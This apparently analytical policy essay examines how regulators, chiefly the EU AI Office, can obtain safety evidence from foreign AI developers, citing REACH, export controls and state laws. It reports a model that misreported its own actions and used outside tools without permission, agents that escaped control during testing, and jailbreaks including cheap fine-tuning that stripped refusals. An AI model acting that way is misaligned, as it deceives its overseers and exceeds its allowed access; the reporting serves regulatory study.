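*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

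OpenAI therefore had strong enough evidence to make it cancel a major product before any customer had used it. Such evidence may exist well before a planned launch, because OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. A regulator might not receive any of it automatically, because the Code of Practice requires a Model Report by the day of release, and a company that cancels the release doesn't have to send one. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra only because the Journal reported the decision, which OpenAI then confirmed.

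The case also suggests that an imperfect alignment test is most useful when there is an earlier model to compare with. OpenAI didn't need to know exactly how often GPT-6.1 Astra would deceive people, because it could see that the model was worse than an earlier one. But OpenAI also set the standard for passing, so outsiders can't tell whether a rival's model already on sale would have failed the same tests.

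### What imperfect tests are good for

A developer or regulator could reply that all this sets too high a standard. Regulators use chemical data despite their serious faults. According to The Decoder, METR judged that Sol was not far above the state of the art, although it trusted none of its three estimates. OpenAI tightened its security around Astra based on a result that only failed to rule something out.

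The AI Security Institute has also shown that an evaluator can compare rival developers' models by running its own tests on them. It found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Earlier tests had shown similar progress in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

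The reply is right about bad results. When a model breaks into a simulated network or lies to a user in a test, the evaluators have learned something important even if their test is crude. The reply is also right about comparisons in which one evaluator gives several models the same tests. It is much weaker when a developer uses a good result to show that its model is safe, because the model may have had too small a budget, faced the wrong situations or recognised the test. A developer that wants to sell a model mostly needs good results, which are the hardest for a regulator to check.

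A disclosure rule should therefore cover every relevant test, including failed and abandoned ones, not just the results a developer chooses to report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out how much a developer might share with outside testers. At the lowest level, the developer makes assertions about its internal tests, including any conflicting results. At the highest, it shares its full test reports, with methods, thresholds and results, and the transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave. The AI Office needs something close to the highest level to notice when a developer has picked the most favourable of three scoring rules.

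### Qualified and independent evaluators

The AI Office has started deciding who should count as a qualified outside evaluator. In July it proposed a scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, and in October it published its response to their comments. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have expertise in the risk concerned and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

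The criteria could narrow the exception in the Code of Practice that lets a company skip outside testing if it finds nobody qualified. If the AI Office published scores, a company would have trouble arguing that a highly rated evaluator was unqualified. But the October report gives only the Office's current views, which the Office says may change. The proposal concerns evaluators whom developers engage, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excluded the independent experts whom the Commission itself may appoint.

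Evaluators will find it hard to stay financially independent if developers pay them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, doesn't rule out payment, but it would bar developers from owning an evaluator, having other significant business with it or making payment depend on its findings. It also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. This protection is especially important because a developer can influence an evaluator by withholding future work, without telling it what to write.

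The letter concerns "embedded" evaluators, who have much the same access as a developer's own staff and typically work in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that outsiders can't properly assess risks from a company's internal systems by testing a model through an external interface. METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. Embedded assessment is the closest AI equivalent to a laboratory inspection, because evaluators can examine original records and question the people who made them.

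The AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November, asks who should grade the evaluators, what they should have access to, and on what grounds a developer may redact their findings. Because these basic questions are still open, EU rules on embedded evaluation are unlikely to arrive soon.

### Standards, and accepting each other's results

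Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) found no standards for the quality of general-purpose AI evaluations. They proposed that the EU aim for internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. Roughly, a test should measure what it is meant to measure, its result should hold outside the test, and other evaluators should be able to get the same result and use the test elsewhere. Progress since then has been modest. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, describes safety benchmarks for systemic risks as still in development.

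Governments are also working together on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, through an international network of ten members that include the EU, the UK, the United States, Japan and Kenya. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not listed as a member, so it may be harder to agree on shared methods for Chinese models.

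Joint testing would help turn such guidance into a standard. If institutes in London, Tokyo and Brussels ran the same tests on the same version of a model, the differences between their scores would show how much the results depend on the laboratory. The institutes could then decide which parts of the method to fix. Until evaluators have done this, a regulator can't tell whether a small difference between two developers' results reflects a real difference between their models.

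Chemicals regulators already accept one another's data under the OECD's *Decision concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data in the Assessment of Chemicals* (1981). According to a Government of Canada document, under a second decision in 1989, members had to inspect laboratories and audit studies, and the duty to accept data applied only to countries that had set up authorities to do this. Published methods were evidently not enough without someone to check that laboratories followed them. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* estimates that the system saves about €309 million a year.

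Countries accept the same data when assessing a chemical, but they don't have to reach the same conclusion about it. A similar agreement for AI could let the EU and the United States use one set of results while disagreeing about how much risk to allow. It would probably save less money on repeated tests than the chemical agreement does, because there are few frontier developers and test results soon go out of date. The bigger benefit would be that an importing country too small to secure its own access to a model could use the results of an institute that had access.

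The OECD took eight years to go from mutual acceptance of chemical test data to compulsory inspections, but an AI test can become too easy for models within months. A standard fish toxicity test can stay useful for decades, whereas Astra had already reached the maximum score on two of Irregular's hacking tests. An AI standard would need to specify how evaluators identify the model, set the computing budget, count refusals and cheating, and keep records, while letting them replace the tasks as models improve.

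## When a developer can refuse, and when its government can stop it from complying

Better test methods won't help the AI Office if developers refuse to hand over their results. A foreign developer can disclose its safety evidence, leave the EU market, or stay and refuse. If it cares mainly about money, its choice comes down to two comparisons. It will disclose rather than leave if:

π > C + qH

Here π is the profit the developer would lose by leaving, and C is the cost of producing whatever evidence it doesn't already have. H is the damage to the developer, such as a recall, a lawsuit or lost customers, if the evidence reveals something bad. The chance of that revelation is q, so qH is the expected harm from disclosure.

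It will disclose rather than stay and refuse if:

pF + rπ > C + qH

The chance of a fine is p, its size is F, and the chance that the authorities take the product off the market is r. A large market is expensive to leave, but its size does little to discourage refusal unless the developer believes it could lose that market.

REACH fits this fairly well. An importer without a registration could lose its right to sell, so r was substantial and most foreign suppliers registered. ECHA couldn't revoke a registration for inadequate data, so registered companies had little to fear from submitting poor data, and many dossiers were poor.

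### An illustration using Anthropic's revenue

The quarterly figures in Sacra's *Anthropic* add up to $33.2 billion in revenue for the first three quarters of 2026. If the fourth quarter matches the third, Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). The EU's share must be smaller, so suppose it is 15%, or $7.5 billion.

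Suppose also that leaving Europe would reduce Anthropic's profit by half the value of those sales. The company would still have to pay for training its models and for most of its staff, so it would save mainly the cost of running the models for European customers. That is why the assumed loss is a larger share of sales than Anthropic's overall operating margin. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, and Fortune reported an operating loss before adjustments.

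The probabilities below, the cost of the evidence and the harm from a bad result are invented.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave for a year | π = 50% of $7.5 billion | $3.75 billion |
| Disclose | $50 million for new evidence + 10% chance of losing half a year's EU profit | About $240 million |
| Stay and refuse | 10% chance of the maximum fine ($1.5 billion) + 2% chance of losing a year's EU profit | $225 million |

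Leaving is by far the worst choice, while disclosing and refusing cost about the same. If the chance of a fine doubled to 20%, refusing would cost $375 million and disclosing would clearly be cheaper. The AI Office's reputation for enforcement therefore matters more here than the exact size of the European market.

The maximum fine depends on revenue in the preceding financial year, and Anthropic is growing so fast that the date of a decision matters a lot. Its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, as 龙 reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, so a 3% fine would be about $138 million. A decision in 2027 would presumably use 2026 revenue, which would raise the maximum to about $1.5 billion. Both fine estimates assume that the Commission can count the whole group's revenue, not only the Irish subsidiary's.

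A developer that expected to pay the maximum fine, 3% of its total revenue, every year might prefer to leave Europe. With a profit of 50% on European sales, it would leave only if Europe provided less than 6% of its revenue, because the fine would then exceed its European profit. With a profit of 11%, the threshold would be about 27%.

Disclosure may also harm a company well beyond Europe. A bad result that became public could drive away customers in America and Japan, or help someone sue the company in California. If it cost Anthropic 15% of its worldwide profit on sales, the loss would equal a year's European profit. The companies with the most alarming results have the most reason to refuse, so the developers that cooperate may not be typical.

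For a chemical maker, the cost of the data usually matters more than what the data reveal. Suppose a manufacturer sells 120 tonnes a year in Europe at €5 a kilogram and makes a 10% profit, or €60,000. The Commission estimated an average cost of €153,000 per substance for the 2013 deadline. If the manufacturer bore all of that, it would need about two and a half years to earn it back. A company with much smaller sales might reasonably give up the European market. A frontier developer can easily afford the tests, so for AI the expected harm, qH, probably matters more.

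### What companies have done so far

None of the large American developers appears to have left the EU because of the AI Act. Even Meta, which refused to sign the Code of Practice, kept its European business. Staying is rational if Meta expects to satisfy the Act in some other way or doubts that the Commission will punish it.

Companies have withheld or delayed individual products, usually because of privacy or competition law. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about four months later than in the United States and Britain, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back several AI features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act. It brought most of them to European iPhones the next spring.

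The clearest case of a company complying with a foreign regulator is OpenAI in Italy. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after publishing more information about how it used personal data and giving people a way to object. But writing a privacy notice is much easier and less risky than handing over the results of weapons tests.

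Meta has held out longer with some of its open-weight models. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still denied European companies and residents the right to use the models directly. This fits the first comparison, because a company that gives a model away loses little revenue by leaving out one country.

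Anthropic's Mythos was also unavailable to most Europeans, in this case because the company considered its hacking abilities dangerous. It gave the preview to only about 200 organisations. The Commission's talks with Anthropic lasted until September, when the cybersecurity agency ENISA got Mythos 5, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

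ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and has no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By contrast, OpenAI had given ENISA both GPT-5.6-Cyber and its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, a Commission spokesperson told Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. Anthropic and OpenAI sell in Europe under the same law, so their behaviour must differ partly because of things the comparisons leave out, such as how each company judges the risk of sharing a model.

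ENISA's access to a model for finding weaknesses in Europe's own software makes it closer to a customer than to an inspector. That access doesn't show that the AI Office could get a developer's test records or test a model over the developer's objections.

### A ban also hurts the country that imposes it

If the EU banned one foreign supplier's solvent, European factories could usually buy the same solvent elsewhere. Frontier models are harder to replace, because few companies make them and a business that has built its software around one can't always switch quickly. The AI Office might therefore hesitate to order a withdrawal, and developers know this, which lowers r in the second comparison.

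European officials have been open about their dependence on American models. The AI and cybersecurity plan that the Commission published in July consisted mostly of recommendations because it relied on negotiated access to those models, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). The Commission would find it hard to negotiate that access while threatening to ban the models.

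A fine avoids this problem, since customers keep the product. The Commission could also restrict a single model while leaving the developer's older ones on sale. Europeans went without Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026, when the American government made it unavailable but Anthropic's other models stayed online. That was disruptive but tolerable, whereas losing every model from a major developer would be much worse.

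### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it couldn't verify the nationality of users on shared cloud systems.

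Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary government checks before release.

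The government was apparently concerned about a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to help find software flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It also argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every company.

Some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept access to the Mythos preview throughout the restrictions (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Two weeks after the order, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, 2026, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos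 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day with additional filters against jailbreaks (German Marshall Fund, *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*). Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

Allies got no special treatment. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The EU had to discuss its access with the White House as well as with Anthropic. Euronews (2026) quoted Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, as saying that such emergency measures "should not be discriminatory".

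### Whether American rules could block disclosure

An order like the one in June would stop a developer from letting the AI Office test a model. The officials in Brussels are foreign nationals, and the June restriction covered access through APIs as well as direct logins, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Flying the European testers to San Francisco wouldn't help either, because under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export.

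By Anthropic's account, the order covered access to the models and didn't mention documents. A bare test score probably isn't controlled technology, because it reveals almost nothing about how to build a model. Source code, parameters and detailed training records could be, if the government chose to control them. A developer couldn't disclose results from classified tests in any case.

The United States has no general licensing rule for model parameters. The Biden administration adopted one for the most powerful closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. The June order showed that the government can still restrict a particular model by letter.

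The Code of Practice lets signatories leave out of a Model Report whatever their national security laws forbid them to share. The AI Act's article on information requests contains no similar exception. If EU and US demands conflicted, a developer would almost certainly obey the US government, because deliberate violations of American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, while the AI Office can only impose a fine or restrict the model.

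If a government bans the export of a model, Europe loses both the evidence and the product, so fewer Europeans are exposed to any risks the evidence would have shown. Allowing the sale but forbidding the disclosure would be more troubling, because Europeans would then be using a model that their regulator couldn't examine. Neither the United States nor China is known to have done this to a frontier developer.

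### Whether Chinese rules could block disclosure

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

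Under the draft, the AI Office could still test a Chinese model through its public API, or download one the developer had already released. It might not be able to get the parameters of an unreleased model, or have a restricted model installed on a European server for testing. Huxiu notes that putting a trained model on a European cloud might also require approval under China's rules on sending data abroad.

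An older law, China's Data Security Law, is a more direct obstacle to handing over test records. Article 36, in force since 2021, forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The Chinese term for law enforcement is broad enough to include administrative regulators, so the ban probably covers the AI Office. A developer could keep its test records outside China from the start, or ask for permission, which Beijing would have a legal basis to refuse.

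Some Chinese companies may have little evidence to hand over. Gu Zhaoqin, a lawyer quoted in Yicai Global's *Compliance, Not Tech, Is First Hurdle for Chinese AI Firms Going Global* (2026), says that many can't produce documents proving that they were complying at the time in question. Gu considers the problem worst among small and medium-sized private firms, so it may not apply to Alibaba. The cost of producing evidence, C, could be high for a company that kept no records, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

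### Tariffs as a reply to regulation

A home government can also defend its developers by threatening other parts of the importing country's economy. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the draft Code of Practice. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. In December, the US Trade Representative named European firms that could face fees or restrictions in the United States, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral.

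These threats mostly concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms and competition, but Washington could make them over the AI Act too. The cost would fall on companies that have nothing to do with AI. If the Commission fined an American developer $1 billion and Washington responded with a tariff on European cars, a carmaker in Stuttgart would pay for it and probably complain to the German government.

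So far the EU has continued to enforce its rules, though perhaps more cautiously than it otherwise would have. It fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case in September 2025, and Trump then threatened a trade investigation. In December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, two years after opening proceedings. Outsiders can't tell how much the threats influenced the timing or the amounts.

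### Models that anyone can download

The EU can tell a developer to stop offering an open-weight model, but it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Unlike stocks of a substance that ECHA has removed from the market, those copies don't run out. A company in Tallinn that keeps the parameters on its own computers can go on using them even if the developer withdraws the model or shuts down.

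European companies have been adopting Chinese open-weight models, partly because they are cheap. Huxiu reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. The American order gave companies another reason to adopt them, since no government can remotely switch off a model that runs on the customer's own hardware. The economist Alicia García Herrero, whom Huxiu quotes, considers these models more attractive to Europe than ever but warns that Europe can't depend on them. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that by October, regulators were worried that companies might be taking on serious risks without realising it.

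The developer of a free model may have no office, staff or revenue in Europe. In the comparisons, π is then close to zero, and the Commission has little chance of collecting a fine. Clearview AI, for example, is an American facial recognition company that collected photographs of Europeans from the internet. It has no office in the EU and argues that EU law doesn't apply to it. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of €90.5 million, and in 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint, saying that the company had ignored the fines.

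DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't quite in this position, since both also offer paid API access.

Open-weight models are also easier to check in one respect. The AI Office or a European university can download the parameters and test them as often as it likes without asking anyone. It still can't see the developer's training records, internal test results or incident reports. For these models, an importing country might do better to spend money on its own testing than on trying to obtain those documents.

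The EU can also regulate the European companies that use the model and the cloud platforms that host it. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, according to 龙, and cloud companies also offer several Chinese open-weight models. The cloud companies have European offices and earn a lot of revenue in Europe. They are the nearest thing to REACH's importer, although the AI Act doesn't currently require them to check that the developer has complied.

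### DeepSeek and the app stores

Regulators have already used intermediaries against DeepSeek. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored it. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

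In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner similarly reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. She had asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or to withdraw the app, and it had done neither. Apple and Google then had to decide whether to remove the app.

DeepSeek was more cooperative elsewhere. When South Korea's privacy regulator raised concerns in February 2025, the company appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads. The app returned in late April after the company made changes. Italy's competition authority closed a separate case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can give false answers.

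So a Chinese developer will sometimes name someone who is accountable and change its practices to keep its place in an app store. But these cases concerned privacy notices and consumer warnings, which are easy to fix, and none of the regulators asked for dangerous-capability tests. Removing the app also didn't stop Italians from downloading the model from other websites and running it on their own computers.

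### Trade law

WTO rules treat goods and services differently, and it isn't settled which an AI model is. Someone in Lyon who sends questions to a model on a server in Virginia is probably buying a service. A model built into an imported robot is part of a good. Downloaded model parameters could be either, and WTO members have argued since the 1990s about how to classify software delivered over the internet.

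If a model counts as a good, the WTO rules that applied to REACH apply to it too, including the ban on unnecessary trade restrictions. For services, a country's duties to open its market depend largely on what it promised for each sector. The EU made broad promises on computer services in the 1990s, before anyone sold access to a frontier model, so a complainant would first have to show that those promises cover AI. In 2021 the EU notified the draft AI Act to the WTO committee that had debated REACH, as it would a rule on goods, so it didn't rely on the Act being only about services.

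A disclosure duty would probably survive a challenge under either set of rules, because Mistral in Paris must disclose the same evidence as OpenAI in San Francisco. Only foreign providers have to appoint a representative, but the foreign governments that objected to a similar difference under REACH never brought a case.

A ban would be harder to defend. In Antigua's 2005 case against American restrictions on online gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body treated a complete ban on a service as a quota of zero. A country can't normally impose such a quota in a sector it has promised to open. The EU could argue that a ban was necessary to protect human life, but it would then have to show that a milder measure wouldn't have been enough and that it hadn't treated comparable European models more leniently.

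Two of the EU's newer trade agreements, with Japan and the UK, restrict demands for source code, with exceptions that include some official investigations. The EU has no such agreement with the United States or China, so these clauses do little to protect most frontier developers. They could matter to a Japanese developer if the AI Office demanded its source code.

WTO rules also limit export restrictions, but make exceptions for national security. The United States maintains that each country may decide for itself when its security is at stake, so a European complaint about a measure like the June order would be unlikely to succeed.

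Even a successful complaint might not lead to a binding result. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, and a government that loses can block a ruling by appealing to it. The EU and China have joined a substitute appeal system, so a Chinese complaint about the AI Act could reach a final decision. The United States hasn't joined, and if it objects to how the EU treats an American developer, it is more likely to impose tariffs than to spend years on a WTO case.

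## AI disclosure rules in other importing countries

A developer that leaves the EU to avoid disclosing safety evidence will meet similar demands elsewhere. California, South Korea and China already have laws that can apply to foreign AI developers, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The United States has no such federal law, although its companies have become heavy users of Chinese models.

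### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Nothing in the text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), limits the law to California companies, though it mostly affects them because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. According to a legal note on JD Supra, California will probably apply it to companies that sell AI products in the state, as it does with other business laws.

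SB 53's main duties fall on developers whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A system card containing these summaries is enough, so the law required a small part of what the leading developers already published.

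SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only in-house, which the AI Act may not cover. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment for these models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

The law doesn't require any particular test or let the state examine a model or take it off the market. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

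Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around its controls counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the July break-in at Hugging Face was not reportable, because nobody was hurt and it happened during a hacking test.

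On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over that break-in. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, an ordinary investigation backed by a subpoena uncovered far more incidents than the disclosure law did. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

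SB 53 has rarely been used. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it when releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). There is no known case against a foreign developer.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and will have 72 hours to report an incident (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). Fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations (AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*).

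The department also has broad authority to write further rules, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This authority may matter more than the fines, because it might let the department ask for more detailed evidence without new legislation.

### Whether the state laws reach a Chinese developer

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others to use, modify or copy, which seems to include posting the parameters online for free. Alibaba's revenue is also far above $500 million. Whether it has to comply therefore depends mostly on how much computing power it used.

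Chinese developers have often stayed well below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, its training took 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the threshold, even though the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in tests that they were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models.

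Some newer Chinese models may have crossed the threshold, but outsiders can't easily tell. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered.

The law also requires less of smaller developers. If DeepSeek crossed the computing threshold with revenue of less than $500 million, it would have to report incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not risk assessments. The law's penalty clause applies only to large developers.

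SB 53 places no duties on a Californian company merely for using a Chinese model. New York's key definitions follow California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York's law probably treats Chinese developers in much the same way.

### South Korea's domestic representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to foreign AI that affects Korean users or markets. A foreign company with no office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any one of three thresholds, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*:

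- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of a million Korean users a day over three months

An article from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, argues that these thresholds exempt all but the largest technology companies and calls the Act largely an "empty shell". But the thresholds are low enough for obtaining safety evidence from frontier developers, since any of the leading American companies would exceed at least one.

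Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT if the systems also meet other criteria, such as using state-of-the-art technology. A foreign company's representative submits the results, and the law treats the representative's violations as the company's own, according to the legal publisher Chambers and Partners.

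By spring 2026, Anthropic was the only overseas AI company to have reported a representative to the ministry, according to Son, a reporter at DigitalToday. It named its Korean subsidiary as the representative and a legal executive from headquarters as the responsible person. A ministry official said OpenAI had the same duty but had not filed.

OpenAI did appoint a representative under South Korea's privacy law, and updated its privacy policy the day before that law's deadline. Weaker enforcement of the AI Act may explain the difference. The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines under the Act for at least a year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000. But the official told Son that companies were still working out what authority a representative would have, and worried more about the effect on their contracts than about penalties. Nobody has reported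 that a foreign developer has submitted safety results.

### China's filing rules

Unlike the EU and the other jurisdictions covered here, China requires approval before release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China, including foreign ones. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator can have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

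The assessment produces new evidence. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers were to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90% of the model's answers were to be acceptable. The model was also to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Officials also test models themselves, so they don't have to trust the provider's score.

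But most of the questions concern what a model says, including whether it contradicts "core socialist values". A model could pass and still be able to escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon. That may change, since Chinese authorities have begun building a safety benchmark for AI models (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). However, the concerns Chen lists are data leaks and false answers.

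No American frontier developer is known to have completed China's filing process for its own chatbot. Apple turned to Alibaba for AI features on iPhones sold in China. The filing rules are only part of the reason, because OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to serve users there. China has one of the world's largest markets and the strictest condition for entering it, but it has apparently obtained no safety evidence from American developers through its filing rules.

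### The United States as an importer of Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of two committees of the House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation's first finding is that these models are widely used but hard to track. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that they accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a company may download a model many times or never use it.

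Two of the three companies investigated, Airbnb and DoorDash, used Chinese models but had not paid a Chinese developer or made a commercial agreement with one, so there was no sale for a regulator to stop. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American infrastructure, one of which summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

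The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. It built its model Composer 2 on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which the public learned only after an independent developer identified the original. Composer 2 resembles the imported chemical mixtures that European inspectors found hard to trace, because buyers see an American company's product.

According to the other findings, companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones. The chairmen also accuse Chinese developers of copying capabilities from American models on a large scale, and Beijing of using low prices to make other countries dependent. The chairmen expect the security risks to grow. If the copying accusation is true, computing thresholds are less effective, because a developer that learns from another company's model can reach the same capability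 with less training of its own.

According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report's 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. The chairmen also want Chinese models to be evaluated systematically and barred from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

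A hospital could learn from a bill of materials that its software contains Qwen, but not whether Qwen is safe. The bill is still a necessary first step, because a regulator can't ask importers for evidence about a model they don't know they have. It would probably have to be compulsory, since a company that builds on a cheap foreign model has little reason to disclose that.

The recommended evaluations would not depend on the Chinese developers either. American testers have already assessed the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. They found that it could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and that work costing about $4,400 cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to 3–6%.

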